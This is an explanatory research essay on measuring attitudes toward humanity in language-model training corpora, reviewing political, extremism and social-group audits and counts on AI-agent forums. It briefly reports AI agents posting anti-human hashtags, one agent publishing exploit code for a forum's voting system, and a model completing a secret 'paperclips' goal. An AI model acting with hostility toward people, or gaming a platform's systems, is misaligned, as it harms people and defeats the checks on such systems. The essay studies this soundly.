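# Designing a corpus audit of attitudes toward humanity

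## The question and the basic concepts

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous collections of text, most of it written by people. Much of that text is about people, usually particular individuals or social groups but sometimes humans as a kind, meaning humanity or people as such. A speech after a moon landing may praise the human species, for example, while a comment under a news story about deforestation may call it a plague. The question is what share of the passages about humans as a kind expresses goodwill, what share hostility and what share indifference.

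The attitudes toward humanity in a training corpus could matter because a program that learns to imitate human writers may pick up their dispositions along with their grammar, and human writing contains cruelty and indifference as well as kindness. A corpus audit, which systematically measures what a body of training text contains, could show how much of each is there. People who think about AI risk disagree about whether this mixture predicts anything about a model's own conduct.

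### How developers make a language model

Developers start by gathering a pretraining corpus, the text from which the model first learns. They measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A typical corpus holds between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Much of the raw text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages that grows by three to five billion a month. Most developers add other sources, such as books, scientific papers and computer code.

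In pretraining, the model receives the opening of a document and predicts the next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next token a higher probability. Repeating this a vast number of times produces a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any kind of document.

A language model needs more than grammar to continue a text plausibly. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay on the research blog of the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a short story that a base model completed. Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been seeking the same job for months. David finally gives her a lukewarm reference that leaves her chances slim. Marks and colleagues argue that the model has to represent what Linda and David each want and believe to write that ending.

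Post-training turns the base model into something people can talk to. Developers train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting it so that the assistant's replies are more often helpful and accurate and less often harmful. The assistant persona is the character that users then meet by default. A base model can already play a rough version of this character. When given a document laid out as a conversation, it writes the assistant's lines as it would any other character's. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's plain-language summary of the essay, describes post-training as adding detail to this character without changing what kind of thing it is.

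### The inheritance argument and the basic doubt

The inheritance argument builds on this picture. To predict human writing well, a model must be able to reproduce the attitudes of the people who wrote it and of the characters they invented. Post-training then forms the assistant from this repertoire. If most of the people in it wish one another well, the assistant should start out with some goodwill toward human beings, and with less if contempt is common among them.

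Some of what assistants write does look borrowed. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human author would. Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4 an unfinished line of reasoning that broke off just before naming a secret goal. The model filled in making paperclips, a stock goal of rogue machines in stories about AI. The researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded that goal. However, the prompt was leading because it presupposed a secret goal. The result therefore shows that the model can draw on the rogue machine stereotype, but it is little evidence of how often the model does so without such a prompt.

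People have written both pleas for universal compassion and justifications of genocide, and a base model that can imitate either has no single level of kindness to pass on. Text is also a skewed record of people. *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, published on Schneier on Security, points out that people are more vicious in online posts and chats than face to face. Someone may rage about an acquaintance online and make up over the phone, but only the rage is likely to end up in a corpus. An audit can measure how humanity comes across in writing, which may well be harsher than how people behave.

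A more basic doubt is that predicting an attitude is different from holding it. A historian may know what a fanatic would say next without sharing the fanaticism, and a model could likewise predict kind behavior without being kind. If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book that warns of catastrophe from superhuman AI, raises this doubt in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...*. It grants that training on human text makes human concepts more prominent in a model, but argues that this helps little, because models learn facts about the word "kindness" that are useful for guessing the next token, and nothing in that makes them act on kindness. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, the site adds that light tuning can make a model profess either virtue or vice, so what matters is the mechanism that selects which persona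 the model presents.

Marks and colleagues do not dismiss this. They attribute goals and values to the assistant character rather than to the model that generates it, and they leave open whether the model has some agency of its own behind the character. Anthropic notes that post-training grew considerably during 2025, and that longer and more intensive post-training might make later systems less like personas. For both reasons, a corpus count can show only which attitudes are available for imitation. Experiments on models are needed to show which of those attitudes post-training selects and whether anything else drives the system. Still, the difference between enacting an attitude and holding it matters less once a model can act, because a model playing a hostile character with control of someone's email account will send hostile emails.

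### What a corpus audit is

Developers know little about what is in their training text. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) observed that people who release a corpus typically describe how they built it but don't document its contents. They ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora using two basic operations, counting features across all the documents and searching for given strings. Among other things, they found that about half of the documents in RedPajama, a corpus that developers used to reproduce the Llama language model, were duplicates.

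Simple searches can find and count surface features such as repeated pages and email addresses, but identifying an attitude requires a person or a model to judge what a passage means. An audit of attitudes therefore takes a sample of documents, labels them under written rules, checks some of the labels against human judgement, and estimates how common each attitude is in the whole corpus.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for politics. They took up to half a million documents from each of six datasets behind openly documented models, set aside those not in English, and used a pair of language models to sort the rest into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. (The phrase "training data auditing" also has an unrelated sense, the one in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language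 Models* (2026): testing whether a particular book or paper was in the text that a model trained on.)

### Stance and sentiment

Sentiment is the positive or negative feeling in a text's language, while stance is the position the text takes toward a named target, in this case humans as a kind. The two can differ. If an aid worker wrote a grief-filled account of a famine, describing empty granaries, parents burying children and officials who looked away, software that scores emotional tone would rate it as strongly negative. Yet the account is plainly favourable to people, because its grief makes sense only if the lost lives were worth a great deal.

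A text can also be positive in sentiment but hostile in stance, such as cheerful prose about how well the forests will recover once people are gone. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs in text, gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which expresses happiness and opposition to Trump.

*Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) measured how much the difference between sentiment and stance matters. People labeled more than 4,000 tweets for sentiment and for stance toward one of five targets. In the training set, 60% of the tweets about atheism used positive language, and 59% were against atheism.

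They then scored an idealised system that knew the correct sentiment of every tweet and converted it to a stance using whichever rule worked best for each target. On a 100-point measure that combines precision and recall, the system averaged 53.1 across the targets, compared with 40.1 for always guessing the most common stance on the target. When they pooled all the tweets, knowing the sentiment did worse than guessing, with a score of 57.2 against 65.2.

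Researchers do not always distinguish sentiment from stance. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists sentiment analysis and stance detection as separate tasks, but its description of sentiment analysis includes how an author feels about a given topic. A study that reports "sentiment toward humans" may therefore have measured stance, or only the general tone of sentences that mention humans. Readers have to check what the labellers did to know which.

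Indifference poses a separate problem because a text that takes no position on humanity, such as a bread recipe, isn't necessarily indifferent to it. Mohammad and colleagues told their labellers to mark a tweet as neutral only if something in it suggested neutrality, and fewer than 1% of the tweets qualified. Indifference to humans as a kind might be just as rare under such a strict rule, because the writer would have to raise the question of whether humanity matters and show that they don't care about the answer.

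### Frequency, balance and treatment

Even with stance defined, "the attitude of the corpus toward humanity" could mean any of three measures. Frequency is the share of documents that discuss humans as a kind. Balance is how stances are distributed across those documents. Treatment is how people fare in text that never mentions humanity.

Frequency and balance are easy to confuse because the number of hostile documents depends on the product of the two. Suppose that in a corpus of one million documents, 1% discuss humans as a kind and 30% of those are hostile. That gives 3,000 hostile documents. A second corpus of the same size, in which 3% discuss humanity and 10% of those are hostile, also has 3,000. A count of hostile documents alone would not distinguish the two corpora, although a document about humanity is three times as likely to be hostile in the first.

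The political audit shows that the two quantities can move separately in real data. In Dolma 3, the main pretraining corpus of the open model Olmo 3, Ceron and colleagues classed 6.0% of the sampled documents as leaning left or right, with 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the example dialogues used for the first stage of the same model's post-training, only 2.6% leaned either way, but left-leaning dialogues outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one. Their "neutral" label covers both documents with no political content and political documents that take no side, so the share of Dolma 3 documents that discuss politics must be larger than 6.0%. In an audit of attitudes toward humanity, a combined label like this would hide an important difference between documents that express indifference to humanity and documents that don't address the subject, such as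 recipes.

Other audits divide their subject along similar lines. *Data Caricatures* (2025) starts with frequency, meaning how much African American Language appears in twelve pretraining corpora. *BeanCounter* (2024), which introduces a corpus of business text, cites an earlier finding that only 0.2% of the documents in one corpus were labeled toxic. It then examines balance, meaning how likely text is to be toxic when it mentions a demographic group. It also warns that rare text may still do harm. The scale of pretraining gives this warning some support, because one token in ten thousand is two billion tokens in a corpus of 20 trillion. Searches up to December 2026 found no published audit of balance in text about humans as a kind.

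Treatment is the hardest of these to measure and probably covers far more text than the other two. The story of Linda and David never mentions humanity, but it shows a man putting his own ambition ahead of a friend. Divorce forums, nursing manuals, war reporting and thrillers are full of people helping or harming one another, without judging humanity as a whole. If models acquire dispositions from what people in text do to each other, this material could influence them more than all the explicit statements about humankind.

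The effect could also be indirect. Marks and colleagues suggest that a model which represents the assistant as a victim of mistreatment might also represent it as resentful, perhaps toward humanity as a whole, since a person in its position might feel that way. A model could learn that pattern from ordinary stories of grievance, even if the corpus contained nothing written against humanity.

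## What existing counts of attitudes in text have measured

As of 6 December 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of attitudes toward humanity as a whole in a pretraining corpus. Two searches of preprints and one of the wider web that day found none, but they did not cover the news, and an AI company could have run such an audit without releasing it. Researchers have counted political positions, extremist speech, harmful web pages and attitudes toward social groups in large bodies of text. Two teams have counted stances toward humans, but in text that AI agents wrote.

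### Political positions in training corpora

The political audit by Ceron and colleagues is the closest template. They used reservoir sampling, which reads through a corpus once and gives every document the same chance of being chosen. They drew 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of three other pretraining corpora, leaving out the code and mathematics sections. On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right. Classifying 100,000 documents took about a day on a single graphics processor, so computing time alone doesn't explain why nobody has done a similar audit of attitudes toward humanity.

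On news articles that people had labeled by hand, the two language models that did the sorting correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, but mislabeled 14% of the neutral ones as political. They labeled at most 6.2% of any corpus political. At a 14% error rate on ordinary web pages, that share would have been well over a tenth, so they must mislabel ordinary pages less often than neutral news. The error rate on ordinary pages is unknown, and for a rare attitude it could decide the result.

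Ceron and colleagues also checked the direction of the imbalance against the reputations of news sites. Of the Dolma 3 documents that the models had classed as political, 1.09% came from left-leaning outlets and 0.20% from right-leaning ones. An audit of attitudes toward humankind could make a similar check only if someone first rated websites on those attitudes.

In a second stage, a language model classified documents by their stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. The model was prompted to judge first whether a text discussed the issue, and then whether it supported the policy, opposed it or took no side. Unlike the left-right labels, this method distinguishes texts that don't discuss an issue from texts that discuss it without taking a side.

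To test the second stage, two people labeled 200 documents from Dolma. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.65, ranging from 0.48 for budget restraint to 0.89 for the environment. Against their labels, the model's precision (the share of its labels that were correct) averaged 0.78, and its recall (the share of true cases it found) averaged 0.84. The researchers picked the 200 documents from clusters of text that resembled policy statements, rather than at random. Even so, no issue had more than 28 opposing documents, and one had only eight. The test shows fairly well how the model handles text about policy, but provides little evidence about its false positives on recipes and product reviews.

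The researchers then gave each corpus a balance score on each issue, (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. The score runs from −1, when every document that takes a side is opposed, to +1, when every such document is in favour. It shows which side is ahead and by what margin, but not how much text there is. Four of the issues in the Pile, the corpus behind the Pythia models, show how much this can hide:

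| Policy | Support | Oppose | Documents taking a side | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 1,061 | 313 | 1,374 | +0.54 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, equality) | 2,697 | 887 | 3,584 | +0.51 |
| Liberal economic policy | 611 | 1,680 | 2,291 | −0.47 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 378 | 1,046 | 1,424 | −0.47 |

The score depends only on the proportion of documents on each side, so a three-to-one split scores 0.5 whether there are four documents or four million. Free markets and budget cuts have the same score, although 1.6 times as many documents in the Pile take a side on free markets. Civil rights and equality score slightly lower than the environment, even though 2.6 times as many documents take a side on them.

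The formula also leaves out documents that take no side. That may be tolerable in politics, but an audit of attitudes toward humanity would then miss indifference. A corpus with ten warm documents, five hostile ones and a thousand indifferent ones would score +0.33 and appear mildly friendly.

The study's best-known result links the models' answers to the corpora behind them. Ceron and colleagues asked each model about 239 statements from seven European countries' voting advice applications, which are online questionnaires that match voters with parties. Each statement had six wordings, and the model answered each wording 30 times with each of twelve instructions, giving 2,160 answers per statement. The researchers averaged the answers into eight scores per model, one for each issue, and compared them with the eight scores of the dataset behind the model. Across seven pairs of models and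 datasets, the correlation averaged 0.88, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in step.

A correlation of 0.88 is high, but each pairing has only eight data points, and five of the seven pairings come from the Olmo 3 family. Pairing Pythia with the Pile gave a correlation of 0.66 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.93), partly because Pythia gave so many unusable answers.

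A bigger problem is that the corpora resemble one another. Ceron and colleagues deliberately chose models whose training data did not overlap, yet the scores of the four pretraining corpora correlate with each other at 0.93 or more. A model whose scores correlate with those of one corpus will probably correlate about as well with the others. A correlation between a model and its own corpus therefore can't show whether the model's political leanings come from that corpus or from something that nearly all web text has in common. The researchers describe the link as an association, not as proof that changing the data would change the model.

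Correlation also ignores the overall level. If a model scored half a point lower than its corpus on every issue, the correlation would still be 1. For attitudes toward humanity, the level matters most. An audit of these attitudes also has only one target, so each model would supply a single point where the political study had eight. To get a comparable figure, an auditor would have to split the target into several questions or compare many models whose corpora really differ.

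Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used keywords to find political text instead of drawing a random sample. They started from a survey on 32 US Supreme Court cases, in which at least 1,500 people per case said whether they agreed with the ruling. For each case, they searched five corpora for related terms. The terms for Baze v. Rees, a case about whether lethal injection is constitutional, included "lethal injection" and "capital punishment". That search found 206 documents in Dolma, an earlier corpus in the same series as Dolma 3. The language model Llama 3 70B then scored each document from 1 (strongly against the ruling) to 5 (strongly for it), or marked it as unrelated. The team labeled 80 documents by hand, and the model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.68.

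Two versions of OLMo, the only models in the study trained on exactly the Dolma corpus, correlated with it at 0.57 and 0.63. GPT-4o also correlated significantly with Dolma, though OpenAI has never disclosed that model's training data. As in the other political study, the resemblance isn't specific to a model's own corpus. Most of the eight models showed no significant correlation with the survey answers. The politics of a corpus can evidently differ from the politics of the public, so a corpus audit is a poor substitute for an opinion poll.

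The two studies had different results for post-training. Ceron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the first post-training dataset of Olmo 3 and the model trained on it, while Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between their models and the post-training data. The studies used different models, questions and ways of finding text, so it is hard to say which result would hold for another subject.

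Keywords work well for court cases, which have names and a small vocabulary of their own. Humankind is much harder to search for, because "human" also appears in "human resources" and "human error", and a writer can condemn the whole species while referring to it only as "we". Xu and colleagues repeatedly dropped a fifth of their retrieved documents and found that the results barely changed. This suggests that the results didn't depend heavily on which of those documents were included, but it can't tell us anything about relevant documents the keywords missed.

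### Extremist and harmful text

Open hostility to humanity is probably rare in a corpus, and rare text is difficult to count. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) had this difficulty in *Beyond the pale* when they looked for extremist speech in a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma. They gave four language models three definitions of extremism. The British government's definition covers ideologies of violence, hatred or intolerance that aim to destroy other people's rights or overturn liberal democracy. J.M. Berger's is based on the belief that one's own group can't survive or succeed without hostile action against another. Alex Schmid's lists many traits, including fanaticism, intolerance and a readiness to use political violence.

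When a single prompt contained all three definitions, the four models flagged from 390 to 1,262 documents in the same sample. One model, Llama 3, flagged more documents under Berger's definition alone than under all three together, which should not happen if it was following the instructions. The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o mini, recheck the results. The counts after the recheck ranged from 217 to 280, so most of the disagreement had come from documents that GPT-4o mini rejected.

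Mattheis, who studies extremist speech, read 30 of the remaining documents closely. Ten contained extremist narratives, and six more were hate speech without such narratives. The rest included news reports about extremists, and political quarrels from other parts of the world that were impossible to judge without local context. The researchers assumed that about half of the remaining documents were extremist or hateful, which gave a rate of roughly 100 in 200,000, or one in 2,000. Dolma has about five billion documents, not counting code, so even if this rate is ten times too high, about 250,000 of them are extremist or hateful.

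Sixteen of the 30 cases were genuine, but a sample that small is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 36% to 70%. More importantly, Nikolaev and Mattheis had no way to find the extremist documents that all the models had missed. Rereading every rejected document was impractical, and they expected a small random sample of rejects to contain almost no extremist text. They therefore call their figure a lower bound. An audit of hostility toward humanity would face the same difficulty if such hostility is equally rare.

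Their figure is not a proxy for that hostility, because extremists mostly set one part of humanity against another. A fascist pamphlet may speak of mankind's glorious destiny while wanting certain people removed from mankind. A courteous essay arguing that the world would be better off without people would probably meet none of the three definitions.

The choice of category can change the numbers enormously. In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), Mendu and colleagues analysed web pages for five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as disinformation, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm. They classed between 2.1% and 4.1% of the text in the web corpora as toxic, about 40 to 80 times the rate of extremist speech in Dolma. The gap probably reflects what the two teams were looking for more than differences between the corpora. Pornography and guides to buying drugs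 online count as toxic under this scheme, but neither is much evidence of what its author thinks of humankind.

The scheme places a third label, "topical", between "safe" and "toxic" for pages that discuss a harm without promoting it, such as a news report on a terrorist attack or an article on preventing suicide. These pages made up 3.4% to 10.6% of the corpora. An audit of attitudes needs this label because a history of a genocide and a call for one use many of the same words, so a simple toxicity filter may treat them alike.

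To build a test set, the researchers had GPT-4o search a million random Common Crawl pages for anything remotely related to one of the harms. This left about 50,000 pages, from which they chose 491 to label so that every kind of harm was represented. This method makes it feasible to collect examples of something rare, but it loses any relevant page that the first pass misses. In a trial, the first pass caught all of about 200 pages. However, the researchers had found those pages through search engines while working out their categories, and a page that ranks well for "how to buy drugs" is easier to recognise than a stray remark deep in a forum thread. The trial therefore doesn't show that the first pass would catch every relevant page among a million random ones.

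### Attitudes toward social groups

Far more work exists on attitudes toward particular groups of people. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the largest labeled collection. The collection contains 527 million English-language Reddit posts from 2007 to 2023, chosen for relevance to race, sexuality, age, ability, body weight and skin tone. Trained coders judged fewer than 10% of the posts in their check samples to be irrelevant. Software has labeled every post for sentiment, emotion and moral language.

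Attitudes toward such groups can't be added up to give an attitude toward humanity, even though everyone is old or young, fat or thin. Studies of group attitudes usually look for differences, for example whether people write more harshly about the old than about the young, and a writer who despises everybody equally shows no difference. A writer may also loathe one group and still think of humanity as sacred. In addition, ISAAC would leave out a post calling people a mistake of evolution unless the post also touched on one of the six distinctions.

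The sentiment labels also describe the tone of the whole post, not the writer's stance toward the group, and the measured tone depends heavily on the software. When Hemmatian and colleagues ran three sentiment tools on identical posts, one classified 20% of them as negative and another 64%. The choice of tool alone could therefore determine whether a forum appears mostly negative.

Another of their labels records how general a post is, from a remark about one gay neighbour to a claim about gay people in general. An audit of attitudes toward humanity has to make the same distinction to separate "my boss is a liar" from "people are liars".

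*Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) takes a different approach, comparing sentences about "we" with sentences about "they" for many models and for pretraining datasets. In Pythia-6.9B, in-group sentences had about twice the odds of being positive as out-group sentences, and about half the odds of being negative. This method comes closer to measuring attitudes toward humanity in one respect, since "we" can mean all people. But "we" can just as easily mean the supporters of a football club, and the method also needs a "they", which humanity seldom has outside science fiction, theology and writing about animals or AI.

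### Ratings of single words

In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2015), Dodds and colleagues collected about five million ratings of common words from native speakers of ten languages. The raters marked how happy or sad each word made them feel on a nine-point scale. The words came from 24 bodies of text, including books, news, tweets, film subtitles and song lyrics, and in all 24 the typical word scored above the neutral midpoint.

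This finding is true of vocabulary, but it doesn't show that human writing is on balance fond of humans, because a word rated in isolation has no target. "Love" scores high whether someone loves their children or loves watching them fail. Averaging the ratings over a passage gives its tone at best, and tone can differ from stance, as in the grief-filled famine account that is favourable to people. Even a high rating for the word "people" would only measure how raters feel when they see the word, not what anybody writes about people.

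Adding a list of target words doesn't fix this. *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (2024) tests a method that combines keywords with the average pleasantness of the words in a paragraph. Its precision was 0.24, so about three of every four paragraphs it flagged as dehumanizing were not. Its recall was better, at 0.75. A version of the language model HateBERT trained for the task had a higher precision, 0.65, but a lower recall, 0.55.

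Dehumanizing language is also an unreliable sign of what people think of humanity. Calling refugees vermin insults them by denying that they are human, and the insult only works because the speaker and the audience think being human is good. A corpus could therefore contain a lot of such language even if the people who wrote it thought highly of humanity.

### Stance toward humans in text by AI agents

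The two counts that do measure stance toward humans come from social networks where every account belongs to an AI agent. These agents are language models that choose and carry out actions such as posting and replying. For *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) collected seven million English posts by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai between April 2023 and May 2024. Humans were the seventh most popular topic. The agents also produced hashtags such as #KillAllHumans, which refers to a fictional "Human Extinction Celebration", and #SaveHumanity.

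Hashemi and Macy selected the posts that discussed humans and had GPT-4o mini judge whether each author's opinion of humans was positive, negative or neutral. The model could also answer that a post expressed no discernible opinion. The researchers dropped those posts, so their neutral label should be less of a catch-all than the political audit's. They scored the remaining posts +1, −1 or 0 and averaged the scores for each agent. The averages formed two clear clusters, one near +1 and one near −1.

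Averaging could have produced part of this apparent split between friends and enemies of humanity. An agent with a single post about humans can only score −1, 0 or +1, and the researchers mention no minimum number of posts when they describe the score. They required at least five political posts per agent when they studied political networks on the platform. They also don't report checking the labels for stance toward humans against human judgement, although they had people label some of the political posts. The result is a distribution over agents, so it doesn't give the numbers of friendly and hostile posts needed for a comparison with a corpus.

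A keyword search can miss many agents that are negative toward humans. Only 91 agents ever used #KillAllHumans, compared with 1,833 that used #AIRights. Yet for a later experiment, Hashemi and Macy drew 1,000 agents whose average score toward humans was negative. A count of #KillAllHumans would have missed nearly all of them, though many may have been rude about people without wanting them dead.

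That later experiment also suggests where the attitudes came from. Most agents on Chirper.ai start with a backstory, a short description of their personality. A classifier given only the backstories could tell agents with positive scores from agents with negative ones 83% of the time, in a test with equal numbers of each. Adding the posts and scores of the agents they were connected to raised this only to 85%. If an agent's opening instructions largely determine its stance, the two clusters reflect the characters the agents were playing more than the text their models learned from. The 4,805 agents that began without a backstory would be better evidence of a model's default attitude. Hashemi and Macy report what those agents talked about, such as AI, cats, food and music, but not how they felt about humans.

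In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) analysed the first nine days of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that launched in January 2026. In that time, 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts. The researchers classed 13,644 of them (9.9%) as pro-human and 646 (0.5%) as anti-human, a ratio of 21 to one. About 90% of the posts fell into neither group.

They found these posts with keywords, but the paper doesn't list the words, so nobody can tell how much the ratio depends on the forum and how much on the keyword lists. A longer or looser list catches more posts. Contempt is also harder to match because it can be worded in many ways, while friendly posts tend to use stock phrases such as "help humans". Suppose that 60% of the posts matching the pro-human list were friendly, and that the anti-human list found only a third of the hostile posts. With no other errors, the true ratio would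 be about four to one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their keywords may overcount or undercount, but they give no error rates that could be used to correct the figures.

Excluding satire, by contrast, would raise the ratio of friendly to hostile posts. The researchers describe the anti-human posts as often satirical but don't say how often. If half of the 646 were jokes, and the lists were otherwise perfect, the ratio would rise to 42 to one. But a model later trained on the forum would still be trained on jokes about exterminating humanity, whether or not it recognized the irony. Whether to count them as hostile depends on whether the audit is meant to measure the authors' opinions or the material available for imitation. Friendly posts can also be insincere, though the researchers raise this possibility only for hostile ones.

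The ratio is also vulnerable to repetition, because about a fifth of the posts were not original. In the largest coordinated operation, 136 accounts posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times, nearly four times the total number of anti-human posts. If that message had contained an anti-human keyword, the ratio would have been below five to one. Counting each distinct text once would remove this risk, but the paper doesn't report the ratio that way.

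Widely read posts presumably matter more, but upvotes on the forum are an unreliable way to weight them. The most popular post, titled "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 upvotes, although the site had only 27,269 agents, so the votes can't represent one reader each. One agent had published working code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system. Weighting by upvotes would change the results, because the top post and the next three all belonged to a group that the researchers classify as social engineering.

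Posts by agents may also reflect what their human operators want. Humans can't post on Moltbook directly, but every agent has an operator, and activity on the site peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. Zhang and colleagues take this timing as indirect evidence that people were running most of the agents interactively instead of leaving them to act alone. An operator who finds robot uprisings funny can ask for a manifesto, and one who has told an agent to be a devoted assistant may get devoted posts. An agent that praises its operator could easily match a pro-human keyword, although it is talking about one person and not humankind.

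Even a flawless count on Moltbook would describe what assistants write after developers have trained them to be polite and helpful to people. A pretraining corpus could be much warmer or much colder toward humanity than a ratio of 21 to one among such assistants suggests.

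## Defining humans as a target and choosing the labels

Counting attitudes toward humanity in a training corpus requires a codebook, the written rules that people or models follow when labeling passages. The codebook needs to define "humanity" because familiar words often cover several different things. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) compared the definitions behind four projects that collect reports of protests. One of them, ACE, counts riots as protests, while ACLED, a widely used dataset on violence and protest, excludes events where the protesters are violent. Hunger strikes count in one project and not in another. A sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows can therefore be correctly labeled a protest under some of these definitions and not under others.

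Halterman and Keith argue that human labellers used to force researchers to define their categories by asking, for example, whether a strike counts as a protest or how many people have to turn up. A language model given only the word "protest" will produce plausible labels without a definition. It would presumably do the same if asked whether a sermon, a horror novel or a paper on overfishing was "hostile to humanity".

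### Which words refer to humans as a kind

"Humanity", "mankind" and "the human race" clearly refer to the target. "Men" does too when it means people of both sexes, as it often does in older writing. For example, the title character of Molière's *The Misanthrope*, whom the philosopher Ian James Kidd quotes in *Philosophical Misanthropy*, includes women when he says that he hates all men.

"People" is both the most useful word and the most troublesome. In linguistics, a generic is a sentence, such as "ravens are black", that generalises without a word like "all" or "most". For *MGEN*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2025) collected generics from 50.5 million documents in Zyda, an open pretraining corpus. They used software to find sentences that begin with a plural noun phrase without "the" and have a present-tense verb, then used a small language model to remove those about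 particular things, such as tigers on the front lawn. This left 3.18 million generics. Apart from function words such as "the", the most common word in them was "people", with 200,946 occurrences, more than twice as many as the next noun, "cells".

That is about one occurrence of "people" for every 250 documents. At that rate, a sample of 500,000 documents, the size of the largest in the political audit, would contain about 2,000 occurrences. The amount of candidate text must be much larger, because the search covered only English generics at the start of a sentence. It would have missed "Humanity is doomed", "We are a cruel species" and "She thinks that people are good".

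However, much of this text is not about humankind. One sentence begins "People are under pressure to make the systems efficient", which is probably about an organisation's staff. Another is "People realize that the best way to control their housing costs is ownership." A third, "Starving people grab the bread first and run with it", could be about hunger or human nature, depending on what comes before it.

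Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues had two people judge whether each of 300 sentences from the collection was generic. The two agreed on 82% of them. But they called 87% of the sentences generic, so two people guessing at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 77%. Reliability is evidently a problem even before anyone labels a sentence's attitude.

Coders can ask "which people?" and check the surrounding text for the answer. "People can't drive", in a complaint about a local roundabout, means the drivers who use it, so it falls outside the target. "People are selfish", at the end of a story about a queue, could mean the people in the queue or humans in general. Coders should mark such cases as uncertain so the auditor can report results with and without them. "Most people" can count as a reference to the target, but "some people" should not, because a writer can despise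 some people and admire the rest.

A coder also has to work out which group a writer means by "we". *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity* uses a questionnaire that asks Americans how often they use "we" to refer to their community, to Americans and to people all over the world, and a writer could mean any of these.

The target "humans" excludes named groups, however large they are. Published questionnaires don't always follow this rule. Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, measured misanthropy partly with the statement "I sometimes feel hatred toward mankind or at least a part of it", which someone who hated only a neighboring country could agree with.

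The target also excludes individuals, unless the author makes one person stand for the species. As Kidd notes, misanthropes can love particular people, but critics of a public figure sometimes treat that person as a symbol of everything wrong with humanity.

Kidd also treats human civilisation and human ways of life as possible objects of misanthropy, and the boundary is less clear for these. A writer who argues that civilisation has made us all greedy is writing about humankind, while one who blames an economic system for harming ordinary people is writing about the system and may sympathise with those people.

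### How good humans are, and what should happen to them

A single for-or-against label combines esteem (how good the speaker thinks humans are) with goodwill (what the speaker wants for them). The two can differ, as when a doctor has a low opinion of a patient but still works all night to save him.

Most people take misanthropy to involve hatred, as Norlock (2021) observes, but several philosophers have dropped that requirement. Kidd, in *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy*, defines it as "systematic condemnation of the moral character of humankind as it has come to be". Under this definition, a misanthrope judges what people are like but need not feel or behave in any particular way.

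Kidd distinguishes four ways of responding to a negative verdict on humanity, the first two taken from Immanuel Kant. The Enemy of Mankind hates people and wants to tear down what they have built. The Fugitive fears people and withdraws from them. The Activist tries to reform them. Kidd's example is Confucius, who found people greedy, lazy and treacherous but hoped to improve them through moral teaching, according to *Why Misanthropy?* (Kidd and Morgan, 2023). The Quietist expects little to change and keeps out of the way, but still does small acts of kindness. All four have low esteem for humans, but only the Enemy clearly wishes them ill. An audit with a single "against humanity" label would put Confucius in the same category as someone who looks forward to human extinction.

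Kidd's account also helps to decide when to code esteem as low. A list of human failings isn't enough, because a critic of misanthropy might accept the whole list and reply that people behave badly mainly in wartime, or that a few psychopaths do most of the harm. The misanthrope claims that the failings are common in ordinary life everywhere. A codebook can therefore code esteem as low only when the speaker presents a fault as typical of human beings. Coders need this rule because a generic sentence can be acceptable despite many exceptions. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although few ticks do, and "humans kill for pleasure" may likewise mean only that some humans do.

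Kidd and Morgan distinguish misanthropes from pessimists, who believe that something about existence, such as suffering or the certainty of death, rules out happiness. A pessimist can think that people are decent but live in a harsh world.

Luke and Maio (2009), in *Oh the humanity! Humanity-esteem and its social importance*, found that their Humanity-Esteem Scale was reliable and captured both feelings and beliefs about humanity. The questionnaire has ten statements, such as "On the whole, I am satisfied with the evolution of humanity", according to Jarrett (2009), in *Do you love humanity?*. The answers formed a single dimension, but esteem and goodwill could still be separate, because a questionnaire can't reveal a dimension that its statements don't cover. The quoted statement expresses an evaluation of humanity rather than a wish for it.

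Luke and Maio also have a one-question version: "Overall, how favourable are you toward human beings in general?" Someone who thinks people are wicked but wants them to flourish has no obvious answer. A coder with a single label for attitudes toward humanity would have the same problem.

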